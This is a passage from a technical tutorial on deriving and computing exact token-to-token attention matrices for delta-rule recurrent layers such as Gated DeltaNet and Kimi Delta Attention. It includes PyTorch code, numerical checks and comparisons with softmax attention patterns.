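The gate still acts from the right, so there is still one number per token pair and head. To write the matrix, let Γ_ij,c be the product of channel c's gates after token j up to token i. The dot products then need a decay factor inside the sum. Let (QKᵀ)_Γ have the entries Σ_c q_ic k_jc Γ_ij,c on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, and define (KKᵀ)_Γ in the same way with k_i in place of q_i. Then

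A = (QKᵀ)_Γ (I + tril(diag(β)(KKᵀ)_Γ, −1))⁻¹ diag(β)

*SDG* (2026), which adds further gates between chunks, writes out KDA's triangular factor in an equivalent form that includes the write strengths. If all channels have the same gate, the formula reduces to Gated DeltaNet's.

In KDA, decay is no longer a separate factor, because the result of applying a diagonal matrix and an erasure generally depends on their order. Decay can also make a zero weight nonzero. Suppose token 1 writes with strength 1 at the key (0.6, 0.8), and token 2 writes nothing and reads with the query (0.8, −0.6). The two vectors are perpendicular, so without decay the weight is zero. If token 2's gates are 1 and 0.5, the dot product becomes 0.48 − 0.24, and token 1 has a weight of 0.24. A scalar gate can only shrink a weight, so it would have left this one at zero. It is therefore impossible in general to say how much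 of a KDA weight was lost to forgetting and how much to overwriting.

The gates also carry information about word order. Zhang, Lin and colleagues leave position encodings out of Kimi Linear's softmax layers and rely on the KDA layers to represent position and favour recent tokens. If a KDA matrix favours recent tokens, this may therefore be partly how the model tracks order, not only a sign that it has forgotten older content.

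Their paper lists parallel matrix forms for thirteen attention mechanisms, including DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA. It omits the write strengths β to save space, so anyone computing weights from these formulas must put them back. For KDA, the accompanying sum over tokens also applies the decay after the erasure, whereas the recurrence and the matrix form apply it before. The order makes no difference in Gated DeltaNet but changes the weights in KDA.

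### Separate erasing and writing

In all these layers, β_t sets both how much a token erases and how much it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replace it with two vectors. An erase gate b_t scales the channels of the key that the layer uses to read old content, and a write gate w_t scales the channels of the new value:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − (b_t ⊙ k_t)k_tᵀ) + (w_t ⊙ v_t)k_tᵀ

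The erase gate works on the key side and does no harm to the matrix. The write gate works on the value side, so the weight of the raw value v_j differs between channels. In channel c it is A_ij w_jc. The simplest remedy is to treat w_j ⊙ v_j as the value, since each token pair then has one exact weight again. With E for the matrix whose rows are b_i ⊙ k_i, and the same decayed dot products as in KDA,

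A = (QKᵀ)_Γ (I + tril((EKᵀ)_Γ, −1))⁻¹

There is no diag(β) at the end because the write gate is already in the value.

Gated DeltaNet-2 loses the guarantee on the size of the weights because its transitions can make a vector longer, which KDA transitions never do. For example, a transition with key (0.6, 0.8), erase gates 1 and 0, and no decay lengthens some vectors by about 15%. Decay may offset this in practice, but the write gates alone no longer cap a token's later influence.

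Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, separate the addresses instead of the strengths. Each token first erases at a learned address e_t with strength γ_t, and then makes an ordinary delta-rule write at k_t:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − γ_t e_t e_tᵀ)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

For training, each token becomes two steps. The erasing step has the key e_t and a zero value and query, and the writing step has the token's usual key, value and query. Applying KDA's formula to this sequence gives a matrix with twice the usual number of rows and columns. The columns for erasing steps multiply zero values and their rows produce no output, so removing both leaves one number per token pair. The paper's formula for the triangular factor omits the inverse, so code based on it would need to add the inverse back.

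The erasures in this layer are harder to see from the write keys. Suppose token 1 writes at (1, 0) with strength 1, and token 2 writes at (0, 1) but erases at (1, 0) with strength 0.9. If nothing else intervenes, a later query (1, 0) gives token 1 a weight of 0.1. A matrix built from the write keys alone would show a weight of 1, because the two keys are perpendicular.

Trained models use the extra address in this way. Li and colleagues found a mean absolute cosine of about 0.105 between e_t and k_t, close to the value expected for independent random directions. In heads that retained at least 90% of their memory per token on average, the separate erasure made up 69.1% of the total erasing strength, about three times the share of the ordinary correction. They measured strength by gate size, so these figures do not show how much content each mechanism removed.

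RWKV-7, a recurrent architecture developed at about the same time as Gated DeltaNet, has a looser transition. In the notation of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh,

S_t = S_{t−1}(diag(d_t) − a_t b_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here b_t is an address vector, not an erase gate. The layer reads the old state at a_t, subtracts the result at b_t and writes the new value at k_t, and these can be three different vectors. There is still one number per token pair, but the computation needs four tables of decayed dot products:

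A = A_qk − A_qb (I + A_ab)⁻¹ A_ak

In each subscript, the first letter is the later token's vector and the second is the earlier token's. A_qk and A_qb include the diagonal, while A_ab and A_ak have entries only below it. In A_ab and A_ak, the decay stops at the token before the later one, because a_t reads the state before the current decay. The formula reduces to DeltaNet's when there is no decay, a_t = β_t k_t, b_t = k_t, and the written key is β_t k_t.

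Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead give a form for RWKV-7 that uses only two tables. This form fails even for two tokens unless the written key equals the vector that addresses the subtraction. KDA ties its vectors together in this way, so it needs only two tables. This is one reason their code for KDA runs almost twice as fast as code for the general form.

### Several writes per token

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) lets each token update the memory n_h times, with a different key, value and write strength each time. This is meant to help recurrent layers track changing states, such as the order of several objects after a series of swaps. With one update per token, a single layer can handle swaps of two elements. More updates allow larger rearrangements.

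The layer runs the ordinary delta rule over a sequence n_h times as long and keeps only the output after each token's last update. In the gated version, each token's decay gate applies before its first update, and the gates for its other updates are 1. *TPTT* (Furfaro, 2025) calls the updates "virtual tokens" and solves for all of them in one triangular system. The printed system has a minus sign where the delta rule requires a plus.

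For a text of N tokens, the exact matrix has N rows and n_h N columns. Token j's contribution to the output at token i is

Σ_m A_i,(j,m) v_j,m

where m runs over the token's writes. In general, no single number multiplied by a single value vector equals this sum. Suppose a token makes two writes, with weights 0.5 and −0.5. Adding the weights gives zero, yet the contribution is 0.5(v_j,1 − v_j,2), which vanishes only if the two values are the same. Adding the absolute weights gives 1 even in that case. The length of the summed vector is a better measure of the token's contribution, but it has no sign and depends on the values as well as the weights.

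A token still has a single weight if all its writes use the same key. Two writes with strengths β_1 and β_2 then act like one write of strength β_1 + β_2 − β_1β_2, whose value is a weighted average of their values. But Siems and colleagues use different keys because identical ones would add no expressive power. Erase-then-Delta Attention also makes two updates per token, but it keeps a single weight because one of them writes a value of zero.

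### Write strengths above 1

So far, β has been between 0 and 1, so an update can remove old content at its key but cannot reverse it. At β = 2, the transition matrix is a reflection that flips the memory's component along the key. Siems and colleagues credit Grazzi and colleagues with showing that letting β range from 0 to 2 makes delta-rule layers better at tracking states. The transition matrix can then have eigenvalues down to −1, and a single layer can compute parity (whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones).

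The formula for A stays the same, but the signs of its entries become more informative. Suppose the first token writes v at key k with strength 1, each later 1 in the input writes zero at the same key with strength 2, and each 0 has a write strength of zero. Each later 1 then multiplies the stored value by −1, so after n of them a query equal to k gives the first token a weight of (−1)ⁿ, whose sign gives the parity of n. A heat map of absolute weights would show 1 for the first token in every row, and one that set negative weights to zero would show its weight switching between 1 and 0.

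Weights can still be negative when β is at most 1, as the −0.24 in the three-token example shows, but repeated writes at exactly the same key can then only shrink an old value towards zero. When β_j can be as large as 2, a DeltaNet weight still stays between −β_j and β_j, because a reflection does not lengthen vectors. In Gated DeltaNet-2, Hatamizadeh and colleagues extend only the erase gate to 2 and keep the write gate between 0 and 1.

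### From the memory readout to the layer's output

Before the recurrence, Gated DeltaNet passes each query, key and value through a linear projection, a short convolution and the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number z by its sigmoid σ(z). It then scales queries and keys to length one (L2 normalisation). After the recurrence, the readout goes through another normalisation, an output gate and a final linear projection. KDA uses the same sequence of steps.

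The steps after the readout do not move anything between tokens. The normalisation is usually RMSNorm, which divides each head's readout by its root-mean-square size r_i and multiplies each channel by a learned factor s. An output gate g_i, computed from the reading token, then scales each channel again. For one head, the contribution to the layer's output at token i is

y_i = Σ_j (A_ij / r_i) W_o (s ⊙ g_i ⊙ v_j)

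where W_o is that head's part of the output projection. The heads' contributions simply add up. With the activations of one run held fixed, the division by r_i is a row scaling that can be folded into A. The factors s and g_i also depend only on the row, but they differ between value channels. They can either stay with the value, as in the formula, or turn A into a separate matrix for each channel.

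Because of the normalisation, doubling every weight in a row also doubles r_i and so has almost no effect on the output. A row of small weights therefore does not mean that the head contributed little at that token. Its contribution depends much more on the output gate and projection. The normalisation also cancels any scaling common to all the queries, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sample code for KDA, for example, divides the queries by the square root of their dimension.

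The type of output gate also affects how to read the signs of the entries in A. Kimi Linear uses a sigmoid gate, which is always positive. Gated DeltaNet uses SiLU, which can be slightly negative, so a positive entry in A may contribute to the output with its sign reversed in some channels.

A already includes the input-side steps applied to queries and keys, because it is computed from the final vectors. L2-normalising a query only scales its row. Normalising a key scales its column and also changes what its token erases from earlier columns.

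The convolution on the values is harder to deal with, because it mixes neighbouring tokens before A applies. Raschka places it immediately before the state update in Kimi Linear. It works on each channel separately and typically covers four tokens, the current one and the three before it. If x_j is the vector that enters the layer at token j, then

z_j = Σ_{m=0}^{3} c_m ⊙ (W_v x_{j−m}),  v_j = σ(z_j) ⊙ z_j

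where c_m contains the learned convolution weights for a distance of m tokens. With σ(z_j) held fixed, the activation is a column scaling that differs between channels. The convolution spreads each input over four columns, so the weight of token j's projected input in value channel c is

B^c_ij = Σ_{m=0}^{3} A_i,j+m σ(z_j+m,c) c_m,c

Terms with j+m later than i are zero. This is exact, but it gives one matrix per value channel (128 per head in Kimi Linear) instead of one per head.

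If each word in "Ana put the letter in the drawer and locked it" is one token, the value at "drawer" mixes the inputs at "letter", "in", "the" and "drawer". A large entry in the "drawer" column could therefore come mostly from "letter". For a single picture per head, the safest option is to keep A as it is and label each column with its four-token window. Averaging B^c over the channels gives one column per input token, but positive and negative convolution weights may cancel.

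The convolutions on the queries and keys instead let neighbouring tokens influence the weights themselves, and neither A nor B^c attributes this influence to those tokens. In Gated DeltaNet, α and β come from a linear projection without a convolution, so within the layer they depend only on the current token's input.

The convolution and output gate each improve Kimi Linear slightly. In tests on a smaller version, removing the convolution raised validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.65 to 5.70. Removing the output gate instead raised it to 5.67.

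### The variants side by side

The transitions in the table multiply the old state from the right, and the last column compares each variant with plain DeltaNet.

| Variant | Transition | Form of the matrix | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | Γ ⊙ the ungated A | Nothing; decay is a separate factor |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) | Same as Gated DeltaNet's long form, with decay inside the dot products | A clean split between decay and overwriting |
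| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Diag(α)(I − (b ⊙ k)kᵀ) | (QKᵀ)_Γ (I + tril((EKᵀ)_Γ, −1))⁻¹, acting on w ⊙ v | One weight for the raw value; the limit on its size |
| Erase-then-Delta | Diag(α)(I − γeeᵀ)(I − βkkᵀ) | KDA's matrix over 2N steps, without the rows and columns of erasing steps | Erasures visible from the keys alone |
| RWKV-7 | diag(d) − abᵀ | A_qk − A_qb(I + A_ab)⁻¹A_ak | The simpler form with two tables |
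| DeltaProduct | Product of n_h factors I − βkkᵀ | N rows and n_h N columns | One weight per token pair |
| DeltaNet with β up to 2 | I − βkkᵀ | Same as DeltaNet | The limit of 1 on weights, which becomes 2 |

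## Computing the matrix from a trained model

The formulas for A use the queries, keys, write strengths and decay gates from one run on one text. An analyst has to record these values exactly as they enter the recurrence, which takes some care because part of their preparation happens inside the kernel, the fast GPU code that runs the recurrence.

### What to record

The easiest place to record everything is the call to the kernel. In OLMo-core, a library for training language models, the layer makes this call through `dispatch_chunk_gated_delta_rule`, after the queries, keys and values have been through the convolution (*Source code for olmo_core.nn.attention.recurrent*). A similar function, documented in NVIDIA's *core.ssm.gated_delta_net*, takes the queries, keys, values, decay and write strengths, as well as an initial state and a switch for L2-normalising the queries and keys inside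 the function.

If that switch is on, the recorded queries and keys are not yet normalised, and the analyst must divide each by its length. Skipping this step can make the matrix badly wrong. For example, an update with a write strength of 0.5 should halve the memory's component along the key. If the key is left at a length of 3, the update instead multiplies that component by 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5, which reverses its sign and makes it larger.

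The decay usually arrives as a logarithm g. FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, defines it and the write strength as

g = −exp(A_log) · softplus(a + dt_bias),  α = exp(g),  β = σ(b)

Here a and b are numbers computed from the token, A_log and dt_bias are learned parameters, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). Since softplus is always positive, g is negative and α lies between 0 and 1.

Many kernels also scale the queries. According to its documentation, OpenVINO's *gated delta net* divides them by the square root of the key dimension, which makes every weight about 11.3 times smaller when that dimension is 128. The analyst needs this factor to compare the matrix with a recorded readout.

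Several value heads often share one set of queries and keys, but each value head needs a separate matrix because it has its own write strengths and decay gates.

### Why the training code does not return the matrix

The kernel never forms A for a whole text. It computes T separately for each chunk, and earlier tokens affect the chunk through the state. vLLM's *hpu_gdn_pytorch*, which runs these layers on Intel's Gaudi chips, solves the triangular systems of all chunks at once because they are independent. Only the state updates and outputs have to run in sequence.

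The blocks inside the chunks therefore show no long-range interaction. If a chunk boundary falls between tokens 2 and 3 of the three-token example, the second chunk contains only token 3, and its block is a single entry, 0. Yet the output at token 3 is 0.82 v_1 + 0.3 v_2, which comes entirely through the state. vLLM's code splits a text of 128,000 tokens into about 1,000 chunks, and their blocks cover only about 0.1% of the pairs of a token and an earlier token.

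According to mzeromiko's *Reading Notes*, the forward function for Gated DeltaNet in the widely used flash-linear-attention library returns a matrix named A along with the output. That matrix belongs to the triangular systems inside the chunks and contains no queries, so it is not the delta-rule matrix, despite its name.

The kernel can still produce the delta-rule matrix A if the identity matrix replaces V, because O = AV. The queries, keys, write strengths and gates stay as recorded. A head with 128 value channels can return 128 columns of A per call, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 32 calls per layer. This method needs no new algebra and also works for KDA, but the result includes the kernel's rounding errors.

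### Solving for the whole matrix

For texts of up to a few thousand tokens, one triangular solve is enough. The following PyTorch function handles one Gated DeltaNet head, with normalised keys and with queries that are normalised and scaled:

```
def delta_matrix(Q, K, beta, g):
    c = g.cumsum(0)
    decay = torch.exp((c[:, None] - c[None, :]).tril()).tril()
    reads = (Q @ K.T) * decay
    lower = (beta[:, None] * (K @ K.T) * decay).tril(-1)
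    system = torch.eye(len(beta)).to(Q) + lower
    X = torch.linalg.solve_triangular(system, reads, upper=False, left=False)
    return X * beta
```

The variable `decay` is Γ, `reads` contains the decayed dot products of queries and keys, and `lower` contains the overlaps between keys that cause the erasures. The solver solves X · `system` = `reads` for X, which avoids computing an explicit inverse. The last line multiplies each column by its token's write strength.

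The solve takes about N³/2 multiplications per head for N tokens, or 34 billion at 4,096 tokens. Storage may run out first. At that length, one matrix takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, and the matrices for all 2,304 delta-rule heads of Qwen3.8-27B would take 155 gigabytes.

### One row at a time

To explain one output, an analyst usually needs only the row for that token. A backward pass through the text computes it without an inverse. It starts with y = q_i and repeats two steps for j = i, i−1, …, 1:

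1. Record the weight A_ij = β_j k_jᵀy.
2. Replace y with α_j(I − β_j k_j k_jᵀ)y.

This is the entry formula read from right to left, with the partly trimmed query carried along instead of recomputed for each pair. The second step needs no matrix, since it only subtracts a multiple of k_j from y and scales the result. For token 3 in the three-token example, with the query (1, 0) and no decay, the pass goes as follows:

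| Token j | y before | k_jᵀy | Weight A_3j | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | (0.82, −0.24) |
| 1 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.82 | 0.82 | (0, −0.24) |

The weights match the row (0.82, 0.3, 0) from the triangular matrix. If the memory had started with a state S_0 instead of empty, the output would also include S_0 times the vector left at the end of the pass, S_0 (0, −0.24)ᵀ. An analyst can therefore stop the pass at any earlier token and know exactly how the remaining output depends on the state at that point.

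Computing a row takes about 2Nd multiplications, where d is the key dimension. At Qwen3.8-27B's full context of N = 262,144 tokens and d = 128, that is 67 million per head. Computing a row for all 2,304 heads takes roughly as much arithmetic as running six tokens through the model. Storing a full matrix at that length would take 275 gigabytes per head, while a row takes one megabyte.

The backward pass is also simpler for KDA, because it keeps the channel-wise decay out of the dot products. α_j becomes a vector that multiplies y entry by entry after the erasure. For Gated DeltaNet-2, the erasing step subtracts (b_j ⊙ k_j)(k_jᵀy) from y, and k_jᵀy is the weight on the gated value w_j ⊙ v_j.

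A similar forward pass gives a column, which shows how much token j's value contributes to each output. It starts with r = β_j k_j. At each later token i, it replaces r with α_i(I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ)r and records the dot product of r with q_i. For token 1 in the example, r is (1, 0), then (0.82, −0.24), then (0.82, 0). The dot products recorded at tokens 2 and 3 are −0.24 and 0.82, as expected.

Computing the whole matrix row by row this way takes about N²d multiplications, which is fewer than the triangular solve takes once N exceeds 2d. It avoids the cubic growth in computation that kept Yang and colleagues from training with the full matrix, because the overlaps between keys come from vectors with only d entries.

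On a GPU, N small steps in sequence are slow, so it's better to move back one chunk at a time. For a chunk with keys K_c, triangular matrix T_c and W_c = T_c K_c, all computed without decay, let the rows of Y be the later tokens' queries after they have passed back through the chunks in between. The weights of the chunk's values in those tokens' outputs are

(Y K_cᵀ) T_c

and the queries then continue to the previous chunk as

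Y − (Y K_cᵀ) W_c

The same two formulas work for the chunk's own queries, with the causal mask applied to the dot products. For Gated DeltaNet, multiplying the finished matrix by Γ entry by entry adds the decay. At 4,096 tokens with chunks of 64, the chunked computation takes 64 steps and about 2.7 billion multiplications per head, instead of 34 billion.

### The TransformerLens function

TransformerLens is a widely used library for studying the internals of language models. Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, added support for delta-rule layers. It wraps the Hugging Face version of a model and attaches hooks, which let users read or change intermediate results. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes the first support for hybrid models as "rough, proof-of-concept implementations".

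The component for Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next has hooks for nearly everything the exact calculation needs. They record the queries, keys and values before and after the convolution, the write strengths, the logarithm of the decay and the readout of the recurrence. Users still have to normalise the hooked queries and keys and repeat them for value heads that share them. The intermediate hooks work only when the model processes a text in one pass, so users who want to study generated text can run the finished text through the model again.

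The component also has a function, `compute_effective_attention`, that returns a token-to-token matrix. Its documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module*, gave this formula in April 2026:

M_ij = (q_iᵀk_j) β_j α_{j+1} ⋯ α_i

This is the matrix of gated linear attention with write strengths added. It differs from the delta-rule matrix because it leaves out the erasures. The recurrence printed above it in the documentation leaves them out too. It decays the old state and adds β_t v_t k_tᵀ, but never subtracts what the memory already held at the current key. The heading still describes it as the gated delta rule.

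A two-token example shows the error. Both tokens have the same unit-length key and a write strength of 1, and there is no decay. If the query at token 2 equals that key, the output is v_2, because the second write fully replaced the first. The exact row is therefore (0, 1), but the formula gives (1, 1), which would make the output v_1 + v_2. The gap widens with more repeats. For four tokens with the same key and write strengths of 0.5, the exact last row is (0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5), while the formula gives 0.5 for every token.

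The formula can also miss a connection. In the second row of the three-token example, it gives (0, 0.4, 0) instead of (−0.24, 0.4, 0), so token 1 seems not to affect the output. Only the diagonal entries are always correct, because no later token has erased anything yet. When a text repeatedly updates the same address, the case the delta rule is designed for, the error can be as large as the weights.

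The documentation warns that the function is approximate, but the only reason it gives is that the hooked queries and keys are not yet normalised. It adds that "accuracy is best when Q/K norms are roughly uniform". The two-token example shows that equal norms would not restore the erasures, because both of its keys already have length one. Normalising first is still essential when adding the erase term, because an erasure with unnormalised keys can amplify the memory.

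For Mamba-2, which has no erase term, the same library has an exact option. This setting, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module*, makes the matrix satisfy a stated equation for the layer's output. The Gated DeltaNet function has no such setting. Users of later versions can test whether its formula has been corrected by giving the function a cache with the recorded values for the two-token example. If the result is (1, 1), the erasures are still missing.

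### Checking a computed matrix

The basic check is to multiply A by the recorded values and compare the result with the recurrence's readout, recorded before the normalisation and output gate. In TransformerLens, the hook for this readout is `hook_recurrence_out`. The check catches missing erasures, unnormalised keys and a forgotten query scale.

Many rows with wrong weights would also pass this comparison. In a head with 128 value channels, it gives 128 equations per row, but the row for token 4,000 has 4,000 unknown weights. For example, if two tokens have the same value v, the weights (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) all give v. Since A does not depend on the values, a stricter check replaces them with random ones, runs the recurrence again and compares the new outputs. Using the identity matrix as the values checks every entry.

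The test texts should include repeated keys, because a formula without the erase term can look nearly correct on a text where keys hardly overlap. Repeating one word many times works well if the model's first layer is a delta-rule layer. From the fourth copy on, the four-token convolution covers only copies of that word, so the keys in that layer are identical. With write strengths of 0.5 and no decay, the exact weights after 100 copies sum to almost the dot product of query and key. The weights from a formula without the erase term sum to about 50 times as much.

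A weaker test is to check that each weight's magnitude, before the query scaling, is at most β_j Γ_ij. A larger magnitude suggests that the vectors are unnormalised or the decay is wrong. But a matrix computed without the erasures also passes, because gated linear attention satisfies the same bound.

Printed formulas can contain errors in the decay that are easy to copy. The output formula in the Gated DeltaNet paper is missing the decay, which WKQ9411 asked about on GitHub in *Question on chunkwise Gated DeltaNet notation*. Simon prints the same formula, despite including the decay in a token-by-token derivation. Any test with decay gates below 1 reveals this mistake.

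Rounding can hide a real error in A or be mistaken for one. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, can change a number by up to 0.4% each time it rounds. In Modular's *gated_delta*, a kernel for Qwen3.5, the tensors for each token use 32 bits, but the state may use bfloat16, so rounding errors can build up over the text. NVIDIA provides a slower version of the kernel because the flash-linear-attention one is not deterministic, so two identical runs can give slightly different results. It helps to compare A both with the plain recurrence, run on the recorded inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, and with the model's own readout. A correct A should match the 64-bit recurrence to ten digits or more, while the comparison with the readout has to allow for the model's lower precision.

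The function above computes the decay Γ_ij by subtracting sums of log gates and then exponentiating, which avoids underflow in long texts. A common shortcut instead multiplies all the gates from the start of the text and divides the product at token i by the product at token j. With gates of 0.9, the product after 1,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The shortcut then computes the decay between tokens 1,000 and 1,010 as zero divided by zero, when it should be 0.35. Within a chunk of 64 tokens, the product falls only to about 0.001, so code that works in the kernel can fail on a whole text. For very long texts, the sums of logs should use 64 bits, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers near −10,000 are about 0.001 apart.

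The model may also have processed the text in pieces. Transformers' *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* corrected an error in Hugging Face's code for Qwen3.5 that made the delta-rule layers silently restart from an empty memory when several tokens arrived at once after an earlier piece of text. A reconstruction check on the second piece alone would have passed, because the matrix and the recorded readout were both computed from an empty memory. Comparing the readouts from a single pass over the text with those from a run in pieces exposes this error.

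## Comparison with softmax attention patterns

An analyst can plot a delta-rule matrix the same way as a softmax attention matrix. The plots may look alike, but a bright cell means something different in each.

The comparison below uses one DeltaNet head without decay, write strengths of at most 1, and queries and keys of length one.

### Signs and row sums

A softmax output is a weighted average, so in every channel it lies between the smallest and largest values. A delta-rule output can fall outside that range. In the three-token example, the second row of A is (−0.24, 0.4, 0). If v_1 is 10 in some channel and v_2 is 0, the head outputs −2.4.

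The second row sums to 0.16, and the third row, (0.82, 0.3, 0), sums to 1.12. A row sum is what the head would output in a channel where every token had the value 1. Dividing a row by its sum does not always give each token's share of a total, since the second row would give weights of −1.5 and 2.5.

A heat map of A therefore needs a diverging colour scale centred at zero. Taking absolute values first would give token 1 a 37.5% share of the second row and hide that raising v_1 lowers the output.

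Absolute values are most misleading when tokens have similar content. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) studies blocking, an effect from animal learning in which an animal that already predicts an outcome from one cue learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it. In the paper's model of the gated delta rule, eight tokens write a value u at key a with strength 0.3. A ninth token then writes the same u at key a + b, where b is perpendicular to a. Without decay, a query equal to b returns 94% less than it would without the first eight tokens.

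In the delta-rule matrix, the last token has a weight of 0.3, and the first eight tokens' weights sum to −0.283. All nine values are u, so the output is only 0.017u. An absolute-value map would show a total weight of 0.583 for this row, even though its output is nearly zero.

### The size of the weights

Besides the limit of β_j on each weight, the squared weights in a row sum to at most 1. This row limit follows from the backward pass that computes the row. Let y be the trimmed query when the pass reaches token j, and let c = k_jᵀy. The weight is β_j c, and the pass then subtracts β_j c k_j from y, which lowers the squared length of y by β_j(2 − β_j)c². When β_j is at most 1, that drop is at least as large as the squared weight, β_j²c². The query's squared length starts at 1 and cannot go below 0, so the squared weights sum to at most 1. Decay only shortens the query further, so the limit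 also holds for Gated DeltaNet and KDA.

The proof fails for larger write strengths. At β = 2, each transition reflects the query without shortening it, so nothing limits the sum of the squares.

A delta-rule row can give substantial weight to many more tokens than a softmax row can. A softmax row can contain at most 10 weights of 0.1, while a delta-rule row can contain 100. If the weights are spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, each is 0.0001 under softmax but can be as large as 0.01 under the delta rule.

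Colour scales need adjusting too. If the kernel divides queries by the square root of a key dimension of 128, no entry can exceed 0.088, so a map drawn on softmax's scale from 0 to 1 would look almost blank. Dividing each row by its L2 norm solves this and loses little, because the normalisation after the readout removes the row's scale.

### Dependence on the tokens in between

Before normalisation, a softmax score depends on one query and one key, and in many models also on the distance between the two tokens. Other tokens affect the resulting weight only through the denominator, which scales every weight in the row by the same factor. The ratio between two weights in a row therefore does not depend on the other keys.

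In a delta-rule row, a token between the earlier token and the query can change these ratios and even the signs of the weights. Suppose token 1 writes with strength 1 at the key (1, 0), and a later query is (0.28, 0.96). With no writes in between, token 1's weight is 0.28. If another token writes in between with the key (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1, the weight becomes 0.28 − 0.6 × 0.936, or about −0.28.

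Tokens before j do not affect A_ij as long as the later queries, keys and gates stay the same. In softmax attention, adding text at the beginning adds terms to the denominator and lowers all the other weights.

Researchers can partly describe a softmax head without running any text by using its query and key projections to calculate which kinds of token match. The same calculation for a delta-rule head gives only the direct term of each weight, β_j k_jᵀq_i, and leaves out the chains through other tokens. A low softmax weight means the query matches that key less well than it matches others, whereas a low weight in A can also mean the key matched well but a later token overwrote its content.

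### Key dimension and induction heads

The first s tokens affect later outputs only through the state S_s. For tokens j ≤ s and i > s, the attention weight A_ij is therefore a dot product r_jᵀy_i. Here r_j is token j's key, scaled by its write strength and multiplied by the transition matrices for steps j+1 through s, and y_i is token i's query multiplied by those for steps s+1 through i. Both vectors have d entries, where d is the key dimension, so the block of A with rows i > s and columns j ≤ s has rank at most d. The whole matrix can still have full rank because it is lower triangular and its diagonal entries can all be nonzero.

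Softmax has no such limit, because the exponential can sharpen small differences between scores. Even with two-dimensional keys spaced around a circle, queries with large enough norms can each put almost all their weight on a different token.

The limit matters for induction heads, probably the best-known label in research on attention patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains them with the sequence ABCAB, where the model must predict the next token. From the second B, an induction head attends to C, the token that followed the first B. Researchers often look for these heads by repeating a long string of random tokens and checking the attention matrix for a bright diagonal stripe.

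Suppose the string has 1,000 tokens and d is 128. Each token in the second copy should put its weight on a different token in the first copy. Applying the limit on squared weights to d perpendicular directions at the end of the first copy shows that the squared lengths of the r_j add up to at most d. The trimmed queries have length at most one, so the squared weights along the stripe average at most 128/1,000, and the average weight on the correct token cannot exceed about 0.36. A search that only accepts heads with an average of at least 0.5 would therefore miss even a delta-rule head that reached this limit.

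*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* finds a similar gap for additive memories with random keys and values. With linear reading, the ratio of noise to signal is roughly N/d for N stored pairs in dimension d, so d has to grow in proportion to N to keep the ratio constant. With softmax's exponential, d only has to grow with the square of log N. In that case, the paper's approximate formula implies that noise equals signal at about 46 dimensions for 100,000 pairs.

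Overwriting also changes the stripe. If B has appeared twice, followed first by C and later by D, a softmax induction head may divide its weight between C and D. A delta-rule head that stores both at the same key with β = 1 overwrites C and puts all its weight on D.

A stripe in A may also come from a different mechanism than an induction head's stripe in softmax attention. In a two-layer attention-only model, the induction head depends on a first-layer head that copies information from each token to the next. The short convolution in a delta-rule layer already mixes the preceding tokens into each key, so the layer may not need that earlier head. The label "induction head" also rests on experiment as well as the attention pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that removing these heads made the model worse at learning from its context. A stripe in A identifies a candidate for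 the same experiment.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of the text. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. A sigmoid gate on the output lets the head contribute nothing without a sink. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), such a gate lowers the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the softmax layers of Qwen3.5 use one.

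Delta-rule rows can sum to anything, so a head doesn't need an attention sink to absorb unused weight, and the output gate can suppress the head's output when it isn't useful. A bright first column in A more likely means that the first token's write was strong and that later updates have neither overwritten nor decayed it. Calling that column a sink could mislead readers, because the head may be retrieving the first token's content.

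### From linear attention to regression

When the keys are perpendicular, A is linear attention with write strengths. If they overlap, T corrects for the overlap much as least-squares regression corrects for correlated predictors.

The backward pass makes the connection exact. At each token it subtracts A_ij k_j from the query, so by the end it has split the query into

q_i = Σ_{j≤i} A_ij k_j + remainder

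Each row of A contains the weights that express the query as a sum of keys plus a remainder, and the output is the sum of the values with the same weights. In the three-token example, the query is (1, 0) and 0.82 k_1 + 0.3 k_2 = (1, 0.24), so the remainder is (0, −0.24).

Linear attention weights are dot products, like the separate correlations between an outcome and each predictor. Delta-rule weights are more like regression coefficients, which account for the other predictors. This also explains why some weights are negative. The query (0, 1) equals −0.75 times the key (1, 0) plus 1.25 times the key (0.6, 0.8), where the negative term cancels the horizontal component of the second. The delta-rule weights, −0.24 and 0.4, have the same signs for the same reason.

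Unlike full regression, DeltaNet goes through the tokens only once. When every β is 1, an exact fit to linearly independent keys would solve KKᵀU = V, but DeltaNet solves (I + L)U = V, where I + L is the lower triangle of KKᵀ including the diagonal. Each correction accounts for earlier keys, but the layer does not revise it for later ones. This single pass is the first sweep of the Gauss–Seidel method, which solves a system of equations by correcting one unknown at a time.

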